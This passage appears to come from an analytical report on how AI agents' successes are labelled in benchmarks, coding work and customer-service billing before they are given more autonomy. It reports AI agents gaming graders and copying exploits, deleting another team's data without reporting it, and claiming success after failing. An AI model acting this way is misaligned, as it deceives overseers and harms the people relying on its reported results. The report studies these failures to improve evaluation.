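Re-grading was the most common reason for rejecting passes on Agents' Last Exam, while instability was by far the most common on Terminal-Bench. Including three newer agents didn't change the Agents' Last Exam result much, with 29 of 133 passes (21.8%) clearing the audit.

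The remaining passes weren't all false. Of the 34 that failed re-grading, 10 failed only because the grader couldn't be rerun. Another 9 failed the tracing check because the audit had reached no verdict on them. Missing evidence therefore counts against a pass, although a split vote counts in its favour. The 22.6% is best understood as the share of passes the audit could confirm.

Re-grading and repeated runs, which don't depend on a model's opinion, account for 50 of the 65 rejected passes on Agents' Last Exam and 90 of the 104 on Terminal-Bench. A company with working graders could therefore get much of the audit's benefit without a model judge.

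### Whether an unstable pass should count

The result depends heavily on whether instability counts against a pass. On Terminal-Bench, the other three checks together rejected at most 55 of the 180 passes, so at least 125, or 69%, would clear the audit if instability didn't count.

An outcome log records what happened, so if an agent paid the right refund on Tuesday, a failed repeat on Wednesday doesn't make Tuesday's label wrong. The stability rule is also very strict, because an agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time has a 41% chance of failing at least once in five runs.

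Over many tasks, good and bad luck largely cancel out. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated unstable tasks, the average score fell on those with a recorded pass and rose on those with a recorded failure. Across all tasks, the average hardly changed for any agent. A company that relabelled only the unstable passes would therefore make an agent look worse than it is.

The label should probably stay "success", with the result of any repeats recorded beside it. Repeats matter most when the promotion covers a single kind of job. In one round of tests, Sonnet 4.6 passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 of them every time. If a manager saw a pass on one of the other 12 and let the agent do that job alone, it would soon fail. Repeats also show when somebody ran the agent several times and logged only the best attempt. To repeat real work, a company needs a safe copy of the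 environment, because it can't, for example, refund a customer five times to test the agent.

Five runs still give only a rough measure of stability. Sonnet 4.6 was unstable on 25% of those 87 tasks, but in a separate round on 50 of them it was unstable on 23 (46%), when the earlier rate would have given about 13. Repeats can also agree with each other but not with the recorded result. Gemini 3.6 Flash got full marks on one recorded task, then scored zero in all five repeats. The task counted as stable because the repeats agreed, so this pass is among the 19 that cleared the audit. The audit should also require the repeats to match the recorded result.

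### Credit for work that nobody did

Reward hacking means getting credit from a grader without doing the work the grade is meant to measure. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, explains it by noting that most measures of AI performance are proxies. A passing test, for example, stands in for working code. A promotion rule adds another proxy by using the number of passes to stand in for reliability.

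Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited the runs of 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark, where some models had looked up published solutions. The average recorded pass rate was 41.5%, but models passed only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. If a promotion rule required 40%, a model with the average recorded rate would qualify only because of the cheating.

Models differ a great deal in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8%, the highest, for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

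As Faisal describes the test, cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario, a user asked for more free space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. If a company's software measured only free space, it would wrongly label this a success, even though it had checked the environment directly.

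Other definitions are narrower. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* counts an action as cheating if the model leaves the permitted scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. An agent that undermines the purpose of a task without breaking a stated rule could therefore be cheating under Gray Swan's definition but not under this one. Before comparing two cheating rates, a company has to check which definition each one uses.

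It also matters who applied the label. UK AISI used a model to read each run and treats its results as a lower bound, because the model may have missed some cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each successful cheat that its review tool found, but it also warns that it may have missed cases.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting shortcuts in Terminal-Bench tasks. Software can detect when an agent takes one, so no person or model judge is needed to label it. This is like a seeded check, but it tests the agent instead of the reviewer. An agent can still escape detection by finding a shortcut nobody planted.

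### A hundred agents and one flawed grader

The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports on an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove, to study how agents collaborate. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check each step, and a grading program accepted or rejected each submission. Accepted proofs went automatically into a library that all the agents could read. The first agent to submit an accepted proof also got permanent credit for the problem, which closed it to everyone else.

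In the first hour, the agents solved 37 problems. Then one agent found a flaw in the grader that let it get credit for invalid proofs. Others found its submissions in the library and copied the method, and in less than half an hour the agents had credit for the remaining 34 problems. The record showed all 71 problems as solved, but the agents had actually solved 37, or 52%.

These false entries also harmed the records of honest agents, because once a worthless proof had closed a problem, an agent still working on a valid proof could no longer get credit for it. A company that ranked the agents by solved problems would have promoted some for cheating, ahead of agents that had worked honestly.

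The instructions forbade cheating and threatened zero credit for it, but only the flawed grader enforced them. About 9% of the agents cheated without hesitation, and another 5% cheated after first refusing. One of them reasoned that the threat was a bluff because it had seen others cheat without consequences. Most agents (62%) never noticed anything and kept working until no problems were left.

The other 24% objected. One checked the library and told three others that the proofs were empty. Another confirmed the flaw in a test file, declined to use it, posted a public warning and filed a bug report. Some demanded that the organisers remove the credit and reopen the problems. Their complaints went to a feedback channel that the researchers read only after the run. Nobody had asked these agents to audit the record, yet they found the problem while it was still spreading. A complaint like this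 should at least suspend the disputed credit until a person has looked at it.

Delaying an audit is risky because a false label can influence other agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by writing forbidden code. The agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. Among those that saw a cheat labelled "accepted", 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

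When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell only from 96% to 68%. The corrected entry still showed them code that passed the test. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record already marked it as accepted. Companies should therefore keep successful work out of a shared library until they have audited it, and remove the work itself if it fails the audit.

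Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. GPT-5.6 Luna was more susceptible. Even with no cheat in the record, 30 of 68 agents cheated when their instructions included one sentence saying that code which passed the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Telling an agent exactly which labels will earn it more autonomy may have a similar effect, so a company that does this should test for it before relying on the record.

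## Coding work: tests, maintainers and transcript readers

Re-running a grading program can show that a recorded pass was genuine, but not that the grader measures what the company wants. This matters a lot in coding, where several kinds of labeller judge similar work. A model can read the session transcript, software can run tests, and a maintainer, a developer who decides what goes into a project, can accept or refuse the change. Other developers may later keep or remove the code. These different labellers produce very different success rates.

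### Two success rates for the same sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. Anthropic couldn't ask these people whether they got what they wanted, so it had a model classifier read each whole session and decide whether the user succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at what they set out to do. This measure is called "judged success". Anthropic left out the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal.

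"Verified success" is stricter. The first classifier must label the user's outcome a success, and a second must find at least one hard signal in the transcript. This can be a passing test, a commit (a saved change to the project's code) that matches the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

| User's expertise at the task, as rated by Claude | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
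| Novice | 15% | 77% |
| Intermediate to expert | 28–33% | 91–92% |

If a promotion rule required a 75% success rate, Claude Code would pass with both groups under the looser measure and fail with both under the stricter one.

Part of the gap comes from sessions that only partly succeed. If a user asks for three bug fixes and gets two, the session can count only under the looser measure. The rest comes from missing evidence. For example, the agent may do everything the user wanted, but the user closes the window without running a test, committing the code or saying anything. These figures don't separate the two causes. Out of 100 novice sessions, 62 would be at least partly successful but not verified. If 30 of those were complete successes that left no hard evidence, the rate of complete success would be 45%, three times the verified rate.

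In 14% of sessions, the user was planning a change or trying to understand existing code, which rarely leaves a hard signal because there is usually nothing to test or commit. Such a session can count as verified if the user says the answer helped, so people who explicitly confirm results raise their own success rate. Anthropic suggests this may be one reason managers had the highest verified rate in sessions that produced code, slightly above software engineers. An agent could exploit this by ending every job with "Does this work for you?", because the user's "yes" would count as a hard signal even if they hadn't checked.

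The two labels in the table also overlap. Claude rated users' expertise partly by what they asked it to verify. Someone who tells the agent to run the tests before finishing looks more expert and also creates a hard signal. Some of the rise from 15% to about 30% may therefore come from the way Anthropic defined the labels. The overlap can't explain all of the experts' advantage, because they also did better on the looser measure, which needs no hard signal.

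Anthropic says its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on most sessions, but that sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. It also doesn't know whether anyone used the code afterwards, which can't be learned from the transcript alone.

### Code that passed the tests but not the maintainers

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. An agent gets a description of a real problem and the code as it was before developers fixed it. The agent never sees the tests for the original fix, but it passes if its change satisfies them without breaking older tests.

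METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares this label with maintainers' decisions. Four active maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes). METR didn't tell them whether a person or an AI had written each one. It also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these.

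METR used that 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted rate would be 34 ÷ 68, or 50%. Without the adjustment, the models' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below their test score. With it, the gap was still about 24 points on average, and maintainers would have refused roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

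Like dividing by a detection rate, the adjustment is imprecise when the sample is small. With 47 human-written changes, the real acceptance rate could be from about 54% to 80%, so the adjusted 50% in the example could be between 43% and 63%. The gap also varied from 18 points for the project scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so it's unclear whether the project or the person was stricter.

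Maintainers refused some changes that had passed the tests but didn't solve the problem or broke other code. They refused others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. A company might not care about style in a script it will use once. But even when METR counted every change that was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the models scored only about half as high as they had on the tests.

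The choice of labeller also changes how long a task an agent seems able to handle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests, but about 8 minutes when it meant getting the maintainers' approval. Both estimates are rough because the benchmark contains few very short or very long tasks, but a company that set an agent's limits by task length would set very different limits depending on which estimate it used.

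Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their changes after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the newest model METR tested, and later ones may do better. However, METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents.

Everyday merges may get less scrutiny than these paid reviewers gave. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked how many comments human reviewers left per thousand lines of code. By June 2026, the rate for AI-assisted pull requests was 36% of the early 2024 rate for all pull requests, and the rate for other pull requests was 46%. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code analysis tool on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. It found new quality problems, some severe, and concluded that a merge doesn't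 reliably indicate good code.

A rejected pull request also doesn't always mean the agent failed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. A project may reject good code because, for example, somebody else has already fixed the problem. If a company records every unmerged change as an error, the agent will look worse than it is.

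### Writing down what a maintainer would refuse

Maintainers can't read every change an agent makes in testing, but they can write down in advance what they would refuse. Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built its FrontierCode benchmark this way. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task and divided their criteria into "blockers", which a change must satisfy to be merged, and lesser matters such as readability. A change that violates any blocker scores zero.

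Ordinary tests check only some of these criteria. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code can't detect the problem. Other software checks whether the agent changed more files than necessary. A model judge assesses qualities that are hard to test, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

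In one task, the agent had to send every warning through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but if a developer later changed where the function sends warnings, the message would split in two. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the change scored zero even though the program behaved correctly.

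Each task's author also tests the grader, first by trying to pass with a deliberately incomplete solution, then by checking whether the grader wrongly fails a valid but unusual one. These are seeded checks on the labeller, and companies could run them on their own acceptance tests.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at its October launch, with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third to sixth among the eight models compared. The tasks changed along with the standards, so stricter labelling alone doesn't explain the drop.

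These scores differ from merge rates because a change that clears every blocker can still lose points on lesser criteria. The share of acceptable changes should therefore be at least as high as the score. The label is also a prediction, since no maintainer reads the agent's code. The software and the model judge apply rules that a maintainer wrote, so they miss any problem the maintainer didn't think of.

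Code that maintainers merge can also have flaws. In 80% of the FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, and Cognition's reviews often found subtle problems in those original changes. In one case, an AI agent found a security vulnerability in code the maintainers had accepted.

### Tests that failed correct code

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

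In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task never mentioned, so a working solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task didn't describe. One task described a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three. In an outcome log, these failures would count as underspecified requests rather than corrections.

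The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and the audit did not cover the other 362. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. METR also had maintainers review changes that failed the tests, and they found a valid change in only 1 of 27 problems. That sample was small and not random. The two figures also measure different things, because a test can be unfair to correct solutions even when the particular solution it rejects is wrong.

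Flawed tests can reward a model for having seen the answer in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. An agent that didn't know about the parameter could fail this task even with a correct solution.

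OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later retracted this advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The count again depended on who labelled the tasks. Engineers identified 249 of the 731 tasks as broken, while AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200. They differed most on tests that were too lenient, which engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

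The highest-scoring model on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80.3% of the tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, it must have passed broken tasks equal to at least 10% of the benchmark. OpenAI's first audit would have missed many undeserved passes because it started from tasks that a model often failed.

### What happens to the code later

A company can also wait and see whether the code lasts. One common measure is the revert rate, the share of changes that developers later undo. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used it in a study of 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, while the share reverted fell slightly.

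Over the same period, the share of pull requests that at least one human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. If lenient review had let through many obvious failures, reverts should have increased. He and colleagues therefore see the flat revert rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out other harms.

A revert rate can stay flat while the number of failures grows. The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, so at a constant revert rate it would have 3.1 times as many changes to undo, and users would encounter more failures.

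The rate also leaves out problems that nobody notices and problems that developers repair in another way. If later code already depends on a faulty change, writing a fix is often easier than undoing the change. He and colleagues looked for such fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after merging another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they were probably just busier. This evidence is weak because the researchers couldn't see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. Neither measure would detect code that works but is hard to maintain, which may cause trouble only after years.

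Companies also revert some code to remove a feature because their plans changed, so somebody has to record the reason for each revert.

A company's choice of how to measure later outcomes can also change which agent it prefers. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days. Developers reverted changes by OpenAI's Codex at about half the rate for human changes, and changes by Devin at about 1.3 times that rate. Revert rates for the other three agents didn't differ clearly from the human rate. But files that Codex had changed needed slightly more later commits than those changed by humans, while files changed by GitHub Copilot needed the fewest.

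Even a single measure can give conflicting results, depending on how it is analyzed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) studied how long 854,139 lines of code stayed unmodified, using 88 combinations of defensible methods. When the researchers treated each line as independent and compared code across projects, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than human code. But one commit can rewrite a thousand lines, so this approach can count a single decision a thousand times. After the researchers accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses found a difference, no more than chance would produce.

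Rahman and colleagues also compared ways of labelling why developers had modified the code. Rules that searched commit messages for keywords agreed poorly with human labels, with a kappa of 0.38. Three language models scored between 0.69 and 0.72, about the same as the agreement between two people. Only the keyword labels suggested that developers modified Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code. For this narrow question, a language model seems a reasonable substitute for a human labeller, and much better than keyword rules, the usual shortcut.

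### Cost, delay and gaming

| Labeller | Cost | Delay | How someone could inflate the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Low once someone has written them | Usually minutes | Write code that satisfies only the tests |
| Model that reads the transcript | Low | Usually minutes | Claim success confidently, or prompt users to confirm it |
| Written merge criteria | More than 40 hours per task for FrontierCode, then low | Usually minutes | Exploit anything the criteria leave out |
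| Maintainer | Skilled work on every change | Hours or days | Submit more changes than maintainers can read properly |
| Revert rate | Very low | Weeks or months | Patch bad code instead of reverting it, or add many easy changes |

The agents that cheated graders showed that tests can be gamed. Tests are probably the easiest of these to game, because an agent can try again until it passes. A careful maintainer is harder to fool but can't keep up with the volume of changes. In 2026, at the company He and colleagues studied, the slowest tenth of changes with a substantive human review took about 73 hours or more from first commit to merge.

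The company can also game the record by choosing the labeller after seeing the results. Before then, it should specify in the promotion rule who the labeller is and the period over which it will count reverts.

A company can combine test results with a maintainer's review of a sample of the changes. Suppose an agent makes 400 changes and 320 pass the tests, a success rate of 80%. The company asks a maintainer to review a random 50 of the passes and 20 of the failures, without revealing which are which. The maintainer rejects 15 of the 50 passes and accepts 4 of the 20 failures. Applied to all 400 changes, those proportions give 320 × 0.7 + 80 × 0.2 = 240 acceptable changes, or 60%. The company can thus estimate how many changes the maintainer would accept from 70 reviews instead of 400, though with some sampling error. It also finds acceptable work that the tests rejected, which it would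 miss if it sampled only the passes.

Later outcomes, such as the 90-day revert rate, are more useful for checking a decision to give an AI more autonomy than for making it. By the time a company has that data, it may have replaced the model that wrote the code. But if many changes that maintainers accepted in March have needed repairs by June, the company has a reason to test its reviewers before relying on more of their labels.

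## Customer-service agents paid by the resolved conversation

The vendor of a coding agent usually earns the same whether or not a maintainer accepts the code. Several vendors of customer-service agents instead charge for each conversation their agent resolves, a model called outcome-based pricing. The vendor defines "resolved" and its software applies the definition, so the vendor labels the outcomes it charges for.

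Two of the largest vendors are Zendesk and Fin. Fin, which was called Intercom until recently, sells an agent of the same name. Salesforce, which completed its purchase of Fin in September, reports that the agent resolves 76% of conversations on average and that the company has more than 30,000 clients (Salesforce, 2026). Here, a client is a company that pays for the agent, and a customer is a person who writes in for help.

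### What counts as resolved

Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists the price of a resolution as $0.99 and describes two kinds. In a confirmed resolution, the customer replies to Fin's last answer with something like "Ok thanks". In an assumed resolution, the customer leaves without asking for more help.

Zendesk introduced a different system in May 2026. If the agent answers and the customer asks for nothing more within 72 hours, a language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent satisfactorily resolved the request. If the model classifies the request as resolved, the conversation becomes a "verified resolution", the only kind Zendesk charges for. Otherwise it is a "contained resolution".

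| What the customer does | Fin | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
| Says the problem is solved | Confirmed resolution, $0.99 | Charge if the model agrees |
| Leaves after an answer | Assumed resolution, $0.99 | Charge if the model agrees, otherwise free |
| Returns later for more help | Fin removes the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation, even in a later billing period | No resolution if this happens within 72 hours; the definitions mention no refund after that |
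| Asks for a person | Free, with one exception | "Assisted escalation", free |

The exception applies when a setting makes Fin collect information before passing a customer to a person. If the customer asks for a person and then stops replying without giving the information, Fin still charges for a resolution. For clients that run the agent inside another company's support software, Fin waits 24 hours before assuming a resolution.

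Fin counts only some silences as success. If its last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replies, the conversation is labeled "abandoned" and the client pays nothing. But the client pays $0.99 when a customer leaves in frustration after an answer, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person. The client also pays if an employee sees that Fin's answer was wrong and steps in before the customer asks for more help.

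Other vendors' rules differ. *What Is Deflection Rate* (Abbas, 2026), written on behalf of Macha, a competitor, compares several of them. When a customer reopens an email thread after more than 72 hours, HubSpot can count a second resolution on the same thread, whereas Fin would remove the first. Fin also charges for screening sales prospects against a client's criteria, at $9.99 for each one it labels as qualified and $0.99 for each one it rejects.

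### One thousand conversations

Suppose an online shop's agent answers 1,000 customers in a month. Afterwards, 300 confirm that the answer helped, 150 ask for a person, and 550 leave without doing either.

| How the shop counts the 550 silent customers | Calculation | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| As successes | (300 + 550) ÷ 1,000 | 85% |
| As failures | 300 ÷ 1,000 | 30% |
| As unknown, and leaves them out | 300 ÷ 450 | 67% |
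| As unknown, and reports both extremes | 300 to 850 out of 1,000 | 30% to 85% |

At Fin's price, the shop would pay $841.50 if silence counts as success and $297 if only confirmations count. Leaving out the silent customers gives a single figure but assumes they fared as well as those who replied.

Reporting the range is more honest, and the shop can narrow it by asking a random 100 of the 550 silent customers whether their problem is solved. If 60 say yes, about 330 of the 550 got help, and the resolution rate is about 63%, give or take five percentage points. In practice many won't answer, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed.

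Zendesk's resolution rate now includes conversations that its own model hasn't verified as resolved. Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 conversations in a month, nobody asks for a person in 850 of them, and the model verifies 700 of those. The shop pays for 700. Until 18 May 2026, its dashboard would have shown a resolution rate of 70%. Zendesk then added contained resolutions, in this case the other 150, to the rate (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026), so the same month now shows 85%. Zendesk told clients to expect the increase. A client that gives its agent more autonomy at 75% would now do so, although the agent is no better.

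In *The AI resolution rate gap*, Jovanović tallied 29,003 conversations that Outlearn, a small support vendor, handled between October 2025 and August 2026. The agent closed 45.9% of them without human help and passed 5.7% to a person. In the remaining 48.4%, the customer left or stopped after a quick answer. If all of those count as successes, the resolution rate rises from 45.9% to 94.3%.

Outlearn competes with Fin and Zendesk, so it benefits if their figures look inflated. Its own 45.9% depends on the agent having closed the conversation, so it doesn't measure how many customers were satisfied either. Outlearn doesn't publish how many customers confirmed that they got help. Jovanović also read the public pages of twelve vendors. Ten advertised a resolution rate, but only three defined a resolution, and none said how many conversations the rate was based on.

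### How many silent customers got help

There is little independent evidence on this, and no large public study seems to have compared Fin's or Zendesk's labels with customer surveys or repeat contacts. A December 2023 Gartner survey, often cited in this debate, found that customers fully resolve only 14% of their issues through self-service. As BizTechReports' *Gartner Survey Finds Only 14% of Customer Service Issues Are Fully Resolved* makes clear, the survey covered self-service in general, so it doesn't test the labels of today's AI agents.

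The best research on customers' silence concerns chats with human employees. *Silent Abandonment in Text-Based Contact Centers* (Castellanos, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2025) studied a US telecommunications company. In 24.4% of its conversations, the customer described a problem while waiting and wrote nothing after an employee joined. Some of these customers had read the employee's answer and were satisfied, while others had left before it came. A model classified 51.8% of them as having left, based on their conversations. Castellanos and colleagues knew of no exception to the practice of counting all such customers as served. An AI agent answers almost at once, so fewer customers should leave before the answer, but those who go silent may still include both satisfied customers and customers who left.

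Fin's deduction for returning customers helps only if unhappy customers come back to the same conversation. Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers and found that only 27% would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. If the others phone or send an email instead, nothing links the new contact to the old label. Zendesk has the same gap because it counts one person's visits through different channels as separate interactions (*About automated resolutions for AI agents*).

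In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel*, evidueMaker (2026) asked other users of Fin in August how often this happens. Three months later, nobody had offered a measured rate. One client with about 2,000 conversations a month had audited its resolutions several times and typically found only a handful of customers who were still struggling. It mostly blamed the customers, for ignoring Fin's directions or disliking a correct answer.

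Other clients have found much worse results. bosbeest (2025), in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, checked 16 conversations labelled "resolved by Fin" and judged that Fin had not solved 9 of them. That would lower Fin's resolution rate across the 40 conversations it took part in from 40% to 17.5% (the post gives 12.5%, apparently by mistake). In the comments on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions*, a client reported that about 30% of roughly 100 tickets had the wrong label under older rules for automatic replies. In one case, an employee took more than 72 hours to answer a customer, and the software counted the delay as a resolution by the AI. People with complaints are more likely to post, so these audits can't give a typical error rate, but they do suggest that the rate varies widely between clients.

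Zendesk's model should catch some failures that customers don't report, but a transcript often doesn't show whether the customer was happy. In *What sentiment analysis can't see*, Potteiger (2026) used GPT-5.4 to estimate customer satisfaction in 70,450 support conversations from a fundraising platform that uses Fin's software. Customers had rated 5.55% of these conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 identified only 31% of the conversations rated 3 or lower, and about half of those it flagged as low had actually been rated low. It classified 91% of the ratings correctly as high or low, the same accuracy it would get by labeling every customer satisfied.

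Zendesk's model has a somewhat different task, since customers can be unhappy with an answer that solved their problem. But even a customer's confirmation can be misleading. Potteiger describes a customer who politely thanked the agent for help with a refund that wouldn't go through, then gave the lowest rating. Under Fin's rules, that conversation could count as a confirmed resolution because the customer said thanks.

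### Disputing a resolution

Clients can at least see what they paid for. Fin's dashboard shows the conversations that led to each charge, and since May 2026 Zendesk (2026) has listed every resolution with its ticket number, type and time. Zendesk also shows why it put a conversation in a particular tier.

Challenging a label is harder. Sher's page describes no way to appeal, and Zendesk refers questions to the client's account representative or customer support. But in *Question about adjustments to my automated resolution usage*, Zendesk tells affected clients that it miscounted their resolutions, corrected the records and charged nobody for the error.

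The client bosbeest couldn't find a way to change Fin's label by hand. At an event in May 2025, Intercom had announced that it would no longer charge for a resolution if an employee replied after Fin. When bosbeest mentioned this on the company's forum, staff replied that the announcement was wrong and that Intercom still charges for the resolution unless the customer asks for more help.

A good reason not to let clients change labels freely is that a client saves $0.99 every time it calls a resolution a failure. It would be fairer for the client and the vendor to agree on a random sample and have a third party label it.

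A client can also gather evidence that the vendor doesn't have. A contributor to evidueMaker's thread recommends checking whether customers in Fin's resolved conversations emailed or called again, first within 72 hours and then within seven days. Someone then reads a sample of those contacts to separate the ones about the same problem from new questions. Where the agent promised a refund, the client should also check the payment record, since agents in customer-service tests often reported success after failing the task.

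### The case for paying by result

A vendor that charges per employee account or per message is paid even if the agent helps nobody, while one that charges per resolution has to cover the cost of failed attempts and earns more only by resolving more conversations. Zendesk's *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* sums this up as "We only succeed when our customers do." Stripe, whose software handles Fin's billing, similarly says the price reflects the value clients receive. Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* agrees that payment for verified resolutions aligns vendors' revenue with business outcomes.

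This is an advantage over the older ways of charging, but it depends on how well the label tracks whether customers got help. Under Fin's rules, the vendor earns as much from a customer who gives up after a poor answer as from one whose problem is solved, but usually earns nothing from one who asks for a person. This gives the vendor some incentive to discourage people from asking. Free handoffs for frustrated customers reduce this problem, and clients can add their own rules for when Fin must pass a conversation on. Zendesk doesn't charge just because a customer stops replying, but it runs the model that decides whether a conversation was resolved, and it earns more if that model is lenient.

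Fin acknowledges the conflict in its advice to buyers. Its *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate* recommends asking who grades the conversation, whether the grade triggers a charge, and what share of "resolved" conversations customers reopen within 24 hours. *AI Resolution Rate* also criticises vendors that treat the absence of a handoff as success, though counting an assumed resolution comes close to doing the same.

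### From a resolution rate to more autonomy

Neither vendor's definition of a resolution includes a rule for giving the agent more autonomy, but clients do use resolutions to decide how much more work to give it. Nucleus Research's *The quantifiable impact of Zendesk AI solutions* (2026) describes organisations that start small, show the value of AI through the conversations it resolves, and then use it more widely as their confidence grows. Abbas recommends calculating the resolution rate separately for each type of request, because easy questions can raise the average.

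That is sensible, but silence means different things for different types of request. A customer who asks about opening hours has no reason to reply to a correct answer, while one who is waiting for a refund can't yet know whether to complain.

Suppose 200 of the shop's 1,000 conversations were about refunds, and 20 of those customers confirmed that they got help, 30 asked for a person, and 150 left without doing either. If leaving counts as success, the agent resolved 85% of refund requests, the same as its overall rate. A shop that required 80% would let the agent issue refunds on its own, even though it had not checked whether any of the payments arrived.

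*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, builds its own agents and uses several measures to decide which version to deploy. Model judges first score each new version on real or simulated conversations, and Nubank trusts a judge only if people agree closely enough when they label the same work. A version that passes then runs alongside the existing one, with different customers assigned to each.

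Nubank compares customer-service agents on their self-service rates, the share of requests handled without a person, and on the scores customers give in a survey right after the conversation. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually improve the survey score by passing hard cases to people, which lowers the self-service rate. Looking at both makes it easier to notice when a change improves one but worsens the other.

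For questions about card delivery, the self-service rate rose by 29 percentage points. The survey score rose by 37 points, to within 10 points of the score for expert employees. Both measures also improved in debt management, but the agent's survey score stayed further below the employees'. Nubank could miss that difference if it looked only at how many customers never reached a person.

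## Utah's AI prescribing pilots: agreement with physicians as the measure

Utah is testing AI systems that renew prescriptions, and it labels their decisions mainly by whether a physician agrees with them. Nubank can ask its customers whether an agent helped them, but patients often can't tell whether an AI was right to renew their blood pressure medicine, because the harm from a bad renewal may take months to appear and a different doctor may notice it.

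State and federal laws technically don't allow an AI program to handle prescriptions. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), Utah officials waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run experiments of this kind. The Office signs "regulatory mitigation agreements", under which the state suspends certain rules for a limited time while a company tests an AI product and reports the results.

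### The agreement with Doctronic

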